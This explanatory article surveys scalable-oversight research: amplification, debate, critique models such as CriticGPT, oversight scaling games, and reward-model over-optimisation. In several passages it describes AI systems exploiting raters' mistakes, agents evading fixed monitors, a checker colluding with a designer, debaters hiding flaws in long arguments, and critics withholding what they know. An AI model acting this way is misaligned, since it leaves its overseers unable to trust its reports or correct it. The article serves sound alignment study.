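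If the model can answer for 8 shuffles, an overseer can find the position after 16 by asking it two questions. Once the model has learned to answer for 16 directly, the overseer can move on to 32. The overseer in these tests was a hand-written program, so the tests don't show that people can split up real work this way.

For a messier, real task such as comparing two plans for a transit system, a person could ask copies of the model to estimate costs, identify passengers each plan would serve badly, and look for risks. Building the system to see how it performed would take about ten years. The person and the copies don't have to do much better than one copy working alone. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies together did 10% better than one, the model would still have something useful to learn from. But someone has to find a way to divide the work that produces at least some improvement.

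In the tests, the model imitated the combined answers, but for many important uses the researchers expected to train a reward model on the assisted person's judgements instead. That would be RLHF with a stronger rater. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the copies also inspect the model itself whenever the model they are using changes.

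The human does less of the work as training goes on. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that if training reached superintelligence, the human role would be minimal and copies of the AI would in effect oversee the AI. The hope is that each version stays trustworthy enough to help train the next.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to ratings. Developers first use ordinary human feedback to train a model that helps with evaluation. Raters then use that model to judge a more capable one, which can help them judge the next. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, so the rater would not have to read the whole book. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. But the assistants have to cover every aspect of the novel, because the model might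 do anything with an aspect that nobody evaluates. If no assistant checks whether the plot comes from an existing book, a model could earn high ratings by copying one.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, suggested having two models argue in front of a human judge and rewarding only the winner. In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of either point. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", in which case the best strategy would be to tell the truth convincingly.

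Debate could also let people check claims too large to verify alone. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob disagrees. Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half whose count he disputes, and Alice gives counts for each half of that. After about 20 rounds they are down to one number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

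Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Training one model on a judge's verdicts resembles solving problems in the class NP, whose solutions a judge can check quickly. With the same limited judge, debate between perfect players could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. The researchers call this an analogy because real debaters aren't perfect and a human judge isn't an algorithm.

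### What would improve the planner but not its supervisor?

In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture pressed Christiano on whether assistants could keep up with the model. They considered a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that helps people predict the consequences. In Christiano's simple version, the planner and supervisor are parts of one network and learn from the same data. The planner is rewarded when people, with the supervisor's help, like the consequences they expect from its plans. The supervisor is rewarded when people, also with its help, judge its answers to be accurate.

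Alfour described how this could fail. At first, people and the supervisor can judge plans up to a day ahead, and the planner learns to avoid plans that cause harm within a day. Then the planner gains the ability to plan years ahead and proposes something whose harm comes much later, and people and the supervisor approve it.

Christiano replied that this story leaves out how the planner learned to plan years ahead. If it learned to reason better, or to chain short predictions into longer ones, why couldn't the supervisor do the same?

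Alfour first answered that the planner would learn by acting in the world. It might search the internet for ways to learn, try ten of them and find that the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the same results, so it could use what worked to understand the planner's proposals. So experience gives the planner an advantage over the supervisor only if developers keep that experience from the supervisor. That can happen in practice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the agents found ways around the monitors that did not learn during training, even though those monitors could read everything the agents did.

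His second answer, which was harder to dismiss, was that the planner might come to depend on tools, stored notes and other systems, or build a successor, until most of the important thinking happened outside its own network. The supervisor could then report everything the planner believed and still miss what the larger system would do. Christiano agreed that this was possible in principle, even for a model with only pencil and paper, but he thought it mostly postponed the problem. People would judge the planner's decision to build a successor like any other decision, and Alfour would need a separate reason why the successor was harder to keep safe than the planner had been. They ran out of time before settling this.

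Christiano worries about a different case, in which the planner has learned some fact about a plan's consequences but the supervisor doesn't use it to answer questions. He is hopeful because training could always make the supervisor report what the planner implicitly believes, and would settle on other behaviour only if it scored better.

The supervisor might well score better by doing something other than answering accurately. People decide which of its answers are accurate, so it can exploit their mistakes just as any other model trained on human feedback can. Christiano's 2022 essay lists a closely related difficulty, which is that a model that understands the world well already has a good model of people, and can easily use it to predict what they would say instead of working out what is true. Sharing a network gives the supervisor access to the planner's knowledge, but the people reading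 its answers still have to work out whether it is telling them everything.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Raters can keep up more easily if checking work takes less skill than doing it. Leike and colleagues assume this is true of many tasks, and give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. If the points are 20 towns with a road between every pair, there are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips. If only some of those roads exist, finding a trip that works may take a very long search. Checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that its 20 roads exist and that it visits each town once.

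Christiano writes that in practical research and development, checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every domain. A mathematician can follow a proof she would never have found, and an engineer can test a design she couldn't have invented. He adds that this claim isn't part of his central plan for making AI safe, so his case for assisted evaluation doesn't depend entirely on it.

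He was answering points 28 to 30 of Yudkowsky's essay on the MIRI website. Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some field will consider options they would never think of. Its outputs act on a world people only partly understand, so people can't tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. He also argues that the most valuable plans would depend on facts the AI had discovered and people didn't know. If people could work out all of a plan's effects beforehand, the AI that made it would be much weaker than they are in that field.

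Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of checking. Researchers usually check whether something works, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) illustrates this with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can test the program on a thousand scrambled cubes. But it might also manipulate the computer's memory to give off mobile-phone signals, and testing it on another thousand cubes wouldn't reveal this.

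Similarly, in a more ordinary case, a rater can confirm that a web page loads without knowing whether its code leaks passwords. Christiano's appeal to research practice is convincing when a fault makes the work fail visibly, but less convincing when the work succeeds and also does harm.

Christiano replied to the Rubik's Cube example by proposing informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer examines the weaker model's reasoning as well as its output, for instance by sharing part of its network. He would combine this with methods for finding situations where a model is most likely to behave badly. He described both as hard problems and said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible.

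Checking a yes-or-no answer is not clearly easier than producing one, because deciding whether "yes" is correct means answering the question. Leike and colleagues say that checking is easier if the model also has to explain its answer, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to write. This claim calls for caution, because the judges in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues had such explanations and were still misled.

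Raters may also have to choose between safety and usefulness. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. People can either trust a design they can't check, or always refuse such designs and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

### Assistants that miss the same faults or keep quiet about them

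An assistant is of little use if it has the same blind spots as the model it checks. Suppose each of ten assistants misses a fifth of all faults. If their misses are independent, all ten will overlook only about one fault in ten million, but if they are copies with identical blind spots, they will all overlook the same fifth. Training then makes this worse by rewarding the faults that get past review.

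Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether small mistakes by one assistant lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggest using several different models and training some to look for and correct errors. If developers could keep the errors within limits, they could argue that each model in the sequence was safe because the one before it was. Without those limits, a long sequence could end up far from what people wanted even if no single step looked bad.

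This remedy is in some tension with informed oversight. Different models are less likely to share blind spots, but Christiano wants the overseer and the model to share a network so that the overseer can see what the model knows. The shared network helps most against deliberate deception. In his outline for Alfour, assisted raters need only give low rewards to actions that the planner knows people would reject on reflection. But a bad habit can win high ratings by chance when neither the planner nor the supervisor knows anything is wrong with it, so their shared knowledge would not expose it.

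In point 35, Yudkowsky raises a more sinister possibility, that the checker colludes with the designer. In his example, the designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could offer the checker half the universe in return for approving a dangerous design. He thinks the bargain could hold if each system could confirm the other's commitment by reasoning about its code, which he says systems of roughly human intelligence could not do.

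Christiano thinks AI systems will at first be too messy for anyone, including other AI systems, to reason about their code in this way. He also argues that developers don't have to rely on the checker's motives, because they can keep training and selecting until they get an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. That selection would favor a checker that raises objections over one that keeps quiet to help the designer.

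This is a good reply as long as raters can recognise a sound objection. If they can't, the same selection will favour checkers that invent convincing faults. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become so good at manipulating people that debates between them are pointless. In 2022 Christiano expected them to become superhuman at research around the same time as at persuasion, or possibly earlier, because developers would mainly train them for research. Models have since out-persuaded elite human debaters, so his expectation now looks less likely to hold. But the listeners in those experiments didn't hear an equally capable opponent answer the AI's false claims, as they would in a debate.

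### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater has to find a lie to refute it. In the theory behind debate, the players have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's count is wrong. Real models have limited computing power. In 2020, after experiments in which people played the debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this limit, which is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

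Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If he picks a step at random for the judge to examine, he has one chance in a thousand of picking the bad one. Alice needn't know where the flaw is either, so she doesn't have to be more capable than Bob.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Making both debaters more capable doesn't necessarily help either, since they can then produce harder arguments. So this problem could remain even if the assistants improved as fast as the model.

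Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as an answer in 2025. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't easily show that the estimator has misjudged any particular step. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent.

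One assumption is that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument in which all 1,000 steps must hold violates this assumption. If the steps are independent and each goes from certain to 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them hold falls to about 37%. The method is better suited to conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, so that a few misjudgements don't matter. It is still unclear how much of the work people want from AI can take that form.

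### Can many small contributions add up to understanding?

Iterated amplification has a problem even if every copy of the model is honest. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky compares it to John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent replies by following rules. The whole system may understand Chinese, but the man can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. Similarly, thousands of decent people could each carry out a small part of a calculation that none of them understands, and their decency would not make the result good.

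Yudkowsky asks whether agents that each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that requires a proper grasp of calculus. He suspects they could do so only by running a program whose purpose they couldn't judge. If that program worked by maximising the agents' approval, he would expect it to learn to manipulate them, so rater exploitation would recur inside the rater.

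Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, and that a system which optimised for the agents' approval would bring back the original problem. But he argued that harmful aims come from particular pressures in training, not from dividing up work in itself. He planned to combine the agents in ways that improve their abilities without introducing such pressures. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break down mental work, and hoped to settle that by testing simple tasks.

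Yudkowsky was more sympathetic to amplification by exact imitation, because a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy. But he thought a system able to learn such copies would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano didn't think perfect imitation was plausible either, so he needed informed oversight to catch what imperfect copies might add.

The two also discussed the limits of amplification. Christiano accepted in 2018 that it can do no better than a person with unlimited time to think, but he expected such people to reach good enough answers eventually. By 2022 he was less comfortable with this limit. He wrote that most known training strategies seem to work only for questions people could answer with a lot more computing power, which "does not always seem good enough".

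A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that assisted oversight could still be useful if amplification failed, because developers could use an overseer only slightly less capable than the model in training. The bluffing example supports this because a penalty for caught bluffs can make honesty score higher than bluffing, even if the rater is slightly weaker than the model. The overseer would still have to report what it found. Developers would also need such an overseer for each new model, which would be harder if one model were far more capable than the last.

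## How well do AI-assisted raters do in experiments?

Researchers have tested whether AI help makes raters better at catching faults, and some have also studied what happens as the models improve. The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out possible faults in an answer and the rater decides whether they are real. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested critiques at OpenAI on summaries of stories and articles.

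Some people wrote misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, and recorded the flaw. Other people then looked for faults, either alone or with eight critiques from a model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The share of reported faults that were valid barely changed (73% without critiques and 71% with them), so the critiques did not simply lead people to report more invalid faults.

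This help cut $g$, here the summary writer's lead over the rater, from about 1.0 to 0.2, using the formula from the bluffing example. A change of that size can reverse the incentive. If a caught bluff loses 1 point in that example, bluffing is worthwhile against a rater who catches 27% of faults but not against one who catches 45%.

Critiques also changed how people rated the model's ordinary summaries. People found something to criticise in 78% of these summaries with critiques, compared with 54% when working alone, and their average score fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra complaints were minor, but people also found more serious errors.

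Even with help from an AI, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. They had no time limit, and the task took at most about ten minutes, so it wasn't especially hard. Saunders and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to harder work.

### Can critics keep up with the models they criticise?

Saunders and colleagues trained five models of increasing ability, each of which wrote and criticised summaries. The stronger models' summaries were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest model's. The stronger models were also better at criticising their own summaries, and this ability improved faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise.

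This supports Christiano's reply that whatever makes the model better at its task can also make its overseer better. But the trend was less clear on the other tasks, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. Their models had also learned by imitating people, whereas reinforcement learning might have taught them to hide faults from their own critics.

A critic may also detect a fault without pointing it out. To test for this, the researchers had a model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model judged which answer was less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, people judged how serious and valid the critiques were, and the answer with the milder criticism won. If the first method picks better answers, the model has some information about their quality that its critiques don't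 convey.

On summaries, the model's own judgement picked better answers than its critiques did, by about the same margin at every model size. The model's judgement also did better on a logic puzzle, though its advantage may have shrunk in larger models. On addition and a reading test, the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues mention that the summary result could have a harmless explanation, since a model might recognise a careless writer's style without detecting any particular fault. But the result also fits Christiano's worry that a model could have information about its work that it doesn't give the people checking it.

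### CriticGPT and its false alarms

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) brought critiques closer to real training. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. According to Leike, a co-author, the team used a planted-flaw method in which contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers, explained each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least one time in three.

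For comparison, contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed the same kind of code themselves. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

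Haste was only part of the contractors' problem. McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors wrote fewer comments than the critic models and sometimes didn't know the programming library in question. The researchers think some people could surely outperform the models. But a developer trains on ratings from the people it hires, and these contractors were typical of them.

CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When it reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT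 reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a mistaken critique.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust how many comments it made, but when it made more, it raised more false alarms as well as finding more real bugs. They don't know which balance would be best for RLHF. In training, every false alarm that a rater accepts lowers the reward for a sound answer.

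Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some, but less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone, and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer false alarms. The contractors therefore helped mainly by rejecting bad criticism, and did little to catch what CriticGPT had missed. If that is typical, raters who work from a critic's comments will mostly miss the same problems the critic misses.

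In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. People with this help did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone, so on these tasks the people and the chatbot must have corrected some of each other's mistakes. This result may not be typical.

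In the experiments on critiques, nobody trained a model to earn the assisted raters' approval, so the experiments don't test an important part of the rater-exploitation critique. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained with and without critiques, but would be expensive. They assume that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and acknowledge that critics might give raters new, consistent and harmful biases. Planted bugs also don't adapt to the critic the way Li and colleagues' agents adapted to fixed monitors.

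### Debate when the judge can't see the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues used. Two copies of a model had access to a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. A judge who could not see the story chose between the answers. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

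| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who could read the story scored about 89% in earlier research, although Khan and colleagues used clearer questions, on which readers would probably do better. So for human judges, debate made up for most of the missing information. The judges were also right more often when they were confident. In one version of debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. A developer could train on only the confident verdicts, though that would leave out the questions where raters most need help.

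Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when models become more persuasive. They generated up to 16 versions of an argument and had another model choose the one most likely to convince a judge, which imitates some of the effect of training for approval. Selecting arguments this way made judges less accurate with a single consultant, because it helped wrong arguments more than right ones, but more accurate with two debaters.

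The consultancy result is rater exploitation on a small scale. The debate result is the best evidence here that changing how people rate can make the same pressure lead them towards the truth. But Khan and colleagues selected among arguments rather than training the debaters. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported promising results from training debaters with reinforcement learning on the same reading test, but the judges were models.

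In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debaters could quote the story, and a program told the judge whether each quotation was genuine. Without this check, the researchers say, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which its answer was right. Debate can therefore help a judge who lacks information, as long as the judge can trust some of the evidence. The judge has no such check when a debater cites an unpublished experiment or a hunch from long experience.

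Earlier experiments had been less encouraging. In two of them, one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly help judges answer questions about QuALITY stories. A later study found that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them.

### Debate when the judge is less able

Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters differed from their judges only in access to the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested differences in ability. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. There were nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, only the debaters could see the article needed to answer the questions. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images,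 debaters and judges had the same information.

When the judge lacked the article, debate worked much as it had for Khan and colleagues. Every judge except the weakest was more accurate after a debate than with neither the debate nor the article. But all the judges, including the weakest, did best when they read the article themselves. If a developer can show raters the missing evidence, doing so is likely to help more than having two models argue about it.

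The benefit mostly disappeared when the judge had the same information but less ability. On text questions without an article, debate significantly helped only one of the three weaker judges, GPT-3.5. It didn't significantly help Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after a debate than when it answered alone, perhaps because it couldn't follow the arguments well enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged copies of itself, but it was no weaker than the debaters.

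Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges had too little practice, since developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates. Training the models to judge might help. More rounds of debate made no significant difference, and more capable debaters raised the judges' accuracy only slightly. The researchers used no human judges, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to people.

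Debate did help judges reject wrong answers, an advantage that overall accuracy can hide. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment in which the consultant argued for whichever answer it believed. Judges were about equally likely to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. In debates where one model defended the answer it believed and another opposed it, judges accepted correct answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong ones much more often.

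A more accurate judge can be less useful for training. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions, as Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the text questions without an article. The other numbers here are invented. One judge accepts 90% of the model's answers, whether right or wrong, and so judges about 77 correctly. A second judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and judges about 75 correctly. The first judge is slightly more accurate, but only the second rewards right answers more often than wrong ones, by 30 percentage points.

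### How success falls as the gap grows

The experiments so far compare methods of helping the rater, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how oversight changes as the overseen model moves further ahead. Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which one side tried to provide oversight and the other tried to evade it. They used the results to give each model an Elo score for each role. The overseer's chance of winning follows the curve from the bluffing example, with about 174 Elo points equal to one point of $g$.

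The researchers then estimated how the models' skill at the game rose with their general ability, measured by their Chatbot Arena scores. A 400-point lead there means users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success when 400 general points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two models is right | 51.7% |
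| Mafia | Identify a player with a hidden role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a fictional scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other games, but a judge could succeed 50% of the time in Debate by tossing a coin, while random play almost never wins the others. So none of the four methods is close to reliable across a gap this large. In the bluffing example, if the rater caught only 10% of bluffs, the penalty for a caught bluff would have to exceed 6 points before honesty earned more than bluffing.

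In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, the overseer's skill rose faster with general ability than its opponent's, so the overseer would do better if both sides' general ability rose equally. In Backdoor Code, the opponent's skill rose faster because stronger models were more likely to write a program that worked despite the fault. Among programs that did work, the stronger models' faults were no harder to detect.

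A developer could try to bridge a large gap in smaller steps, much as in recursive reward modelling, with each model overseeing a slightly more capable one. Every step has to succeed, so if each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ succeed is $p^n$.

Suppose the model to be overseen is 800 general points ahead, and each general point adds one point of skill at the game. Suppose also that an overseer leads by 400 points when both sides have the same general ability. These numbers are invented, but they show how smaller steps can help:

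| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail, and in this example four steps work best. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, dividing the work would lower the success rate. Against a model 400 points ahead, for example, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues' reported success rates for their games already assume the best number of steps, so adding more wouldn't improve them.

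As in the bluffing example, these success rates depend on the size of the gap, not on how quickly it opened. But developers can work in smaller steps only if they have already trained models of intermediate ability.

The estimates are uncertain. Researchers prompted the models to play these roles rather than training them to, and no people took part. Chatbot Arena scores depend partly on users' tastes. The step-by-step calculation also assumes a model that has passed oversight can be trusted to oversee the next, but a hidden flaw could carry over. The percentages are therefore less reliable as forecasts of how often oversight would fail in practice than as evidence that large gaps make it much harder.

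### When the supervisor stays behind

Another approach is to accept that the supervisor will be weaker and study how much a strong model can still learn from it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this research, called weak-to-strong generalisation, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began in 2023. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it ends up better at the task than its supervisor.

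That might work because the strong model has already learned a great deal from its original training data. It may be able to tell good code from bad, for example, so the labels need only show which distinction the developers care about. The researchers then measure how far the strong model moves from the supervisor's score towards the score it would reach with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, a model that reaches 75% has covered half the distance.

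As with human ratings, random mistakes do less harm than the predictable ones that Yudkowsky describes. If the supervisor's only mistake is to approve bad answers that include an impressive citation, the strong model can match every label by learning what impresses the supervisor, even if it knows enough to do better.

If weak-to-strong generalisation works well, the model won't copy every mistake its raters make, so a static or even widening capability gap is less harmful than it seems. But the rater-exploitation critique concerns the mistakes that raters share, which are the ones a model can most easily learn. Results from experiments in which a small model provides the labels apply to human raters only if the small model's mistakes resemble theirs.

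### Do developers use these methods?

It is unclear how much AI developers use these methods to train their products. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield write that there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using such protocols in production. They say this in passing, in a review of earlier work, and a company could use AI-assisted rating without documenting it publicly. For example, Anthropic's statement that crowd workers compare answers for Opus 5 doesn't by itself show whether those workers have AI help.

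The claim also depends on what counts as such a protocol. Developers use AI graders to supply rewards and AI reviewers to check code, but neither necessarily helps a person judge better. The CriticGPT study came closest to ordinary practice because it used OpenAI's own training data and contractors, but even that study did not train a model on the assisted ratings.

Informal AI help has become common. Bodkin and colleagues cite an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said staff have little choice but to have one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, read what another has produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, said he barely looks at raw code any more.

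Bodkin and colleagues worry that the volume of AI work will overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Critiques like CriticGPT's would add to that volume if each still needs careful human review. At 50 minutes per item, a contractor can finish fewer than ten in an eight-hour day.

Relying on AI help may also make people worse at checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, published in 2026, in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood less and were worse at reading and debugging code. Raters who mostly accept or reject a critic's suggestions could lose skill in the same way, making them less able to notice when the critic is wrong. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more carefully,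 which suggests that AI developers could partly address this problem by sometimes asking raters to explain their verdicts without AI help.

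## Do larger reward models remove the problem?

Instead of helping the raters, developers can improve the reward model. A larger one, trained on more comparisons, should predict raters' judgements more accurately and leave fewer prediction errors to exploit. Researchers have found this effect and measured it in some detail, but a better reward model reduces only one of the two kinds of error that RLHF can exploit.

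### A model in place of the raters

To measure over-optimisation, researchers have to know the true quality of a model's answers at every stage of training, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a gold-standard reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and defined an answer's true reward as this model's score.

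The gold model compared pairs of answers and always labelled the one it scored higher as the better answer. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised answers against one of the smaller models, called the proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

The researchers optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

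One of the test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among a hundred, the proxy scored a description of a tornado full of sharp debris highest. It badly overrated that answer, giving it 0.90 when the gold model gave it −0.34.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas describe the gold score. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, so that $d$ grows as the policy drifts. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain in gold score is

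$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the initial rise, and $\beta$ governs how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the drift penalty, which is usually written with the same letter.) The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be exact near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

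The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a $d$ of about 4.5.

| $d$ | Gold score if $\beta = 0.5$ | Gold score if $\beta = 0.4$ |
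|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 8 | −0.32 | 1.35 |
| 12 | −2.91 | 0.07 |

The difference between the two columns imitates the effect of a larger reward model. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ by a fifth raises the best achievable score by about a third and lets the policy drift much further before the answers get worse. But they still get worse eventually, and a developer who kept training until $d$ reached 12 would lose almost all of the gain even with the better reward model.

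Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for both coefficients. Part of the shortfall comes from selecting answers by a noisy score. If the proxy's score is true quality plus random noise, a very high score is probably due partly to noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. The proxy therefore overestimates the quality of high-scoring answers, but this effect can't make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score would still mean a better answer on average.

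They think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers might always have been better in the training data, so the proxy gives a rambling ten-page answer a very high score. On this account, the decline in $\beta$ means larger reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy stopped the policy earlier on the curve but didn't measurably raise the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

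### More comparisons and fresh comparisons

Reward models also improve with more data. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily with more. But the researchers found no simple law for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a scaling law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%, and doubling the score achieved with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

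The theory behind this law treats optimisation as picking the best of many random candidates. The tallest of 100 randomly chosen people is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the tallest of 10,000 only about 3.9. In the simplified model, a policy that may drift by a KL divergence of $K$, guided by $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

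where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. More drift is useless once the comparisons are the bottleneck, and with an imperfect proxy it risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore suggest letting the permitted drift grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

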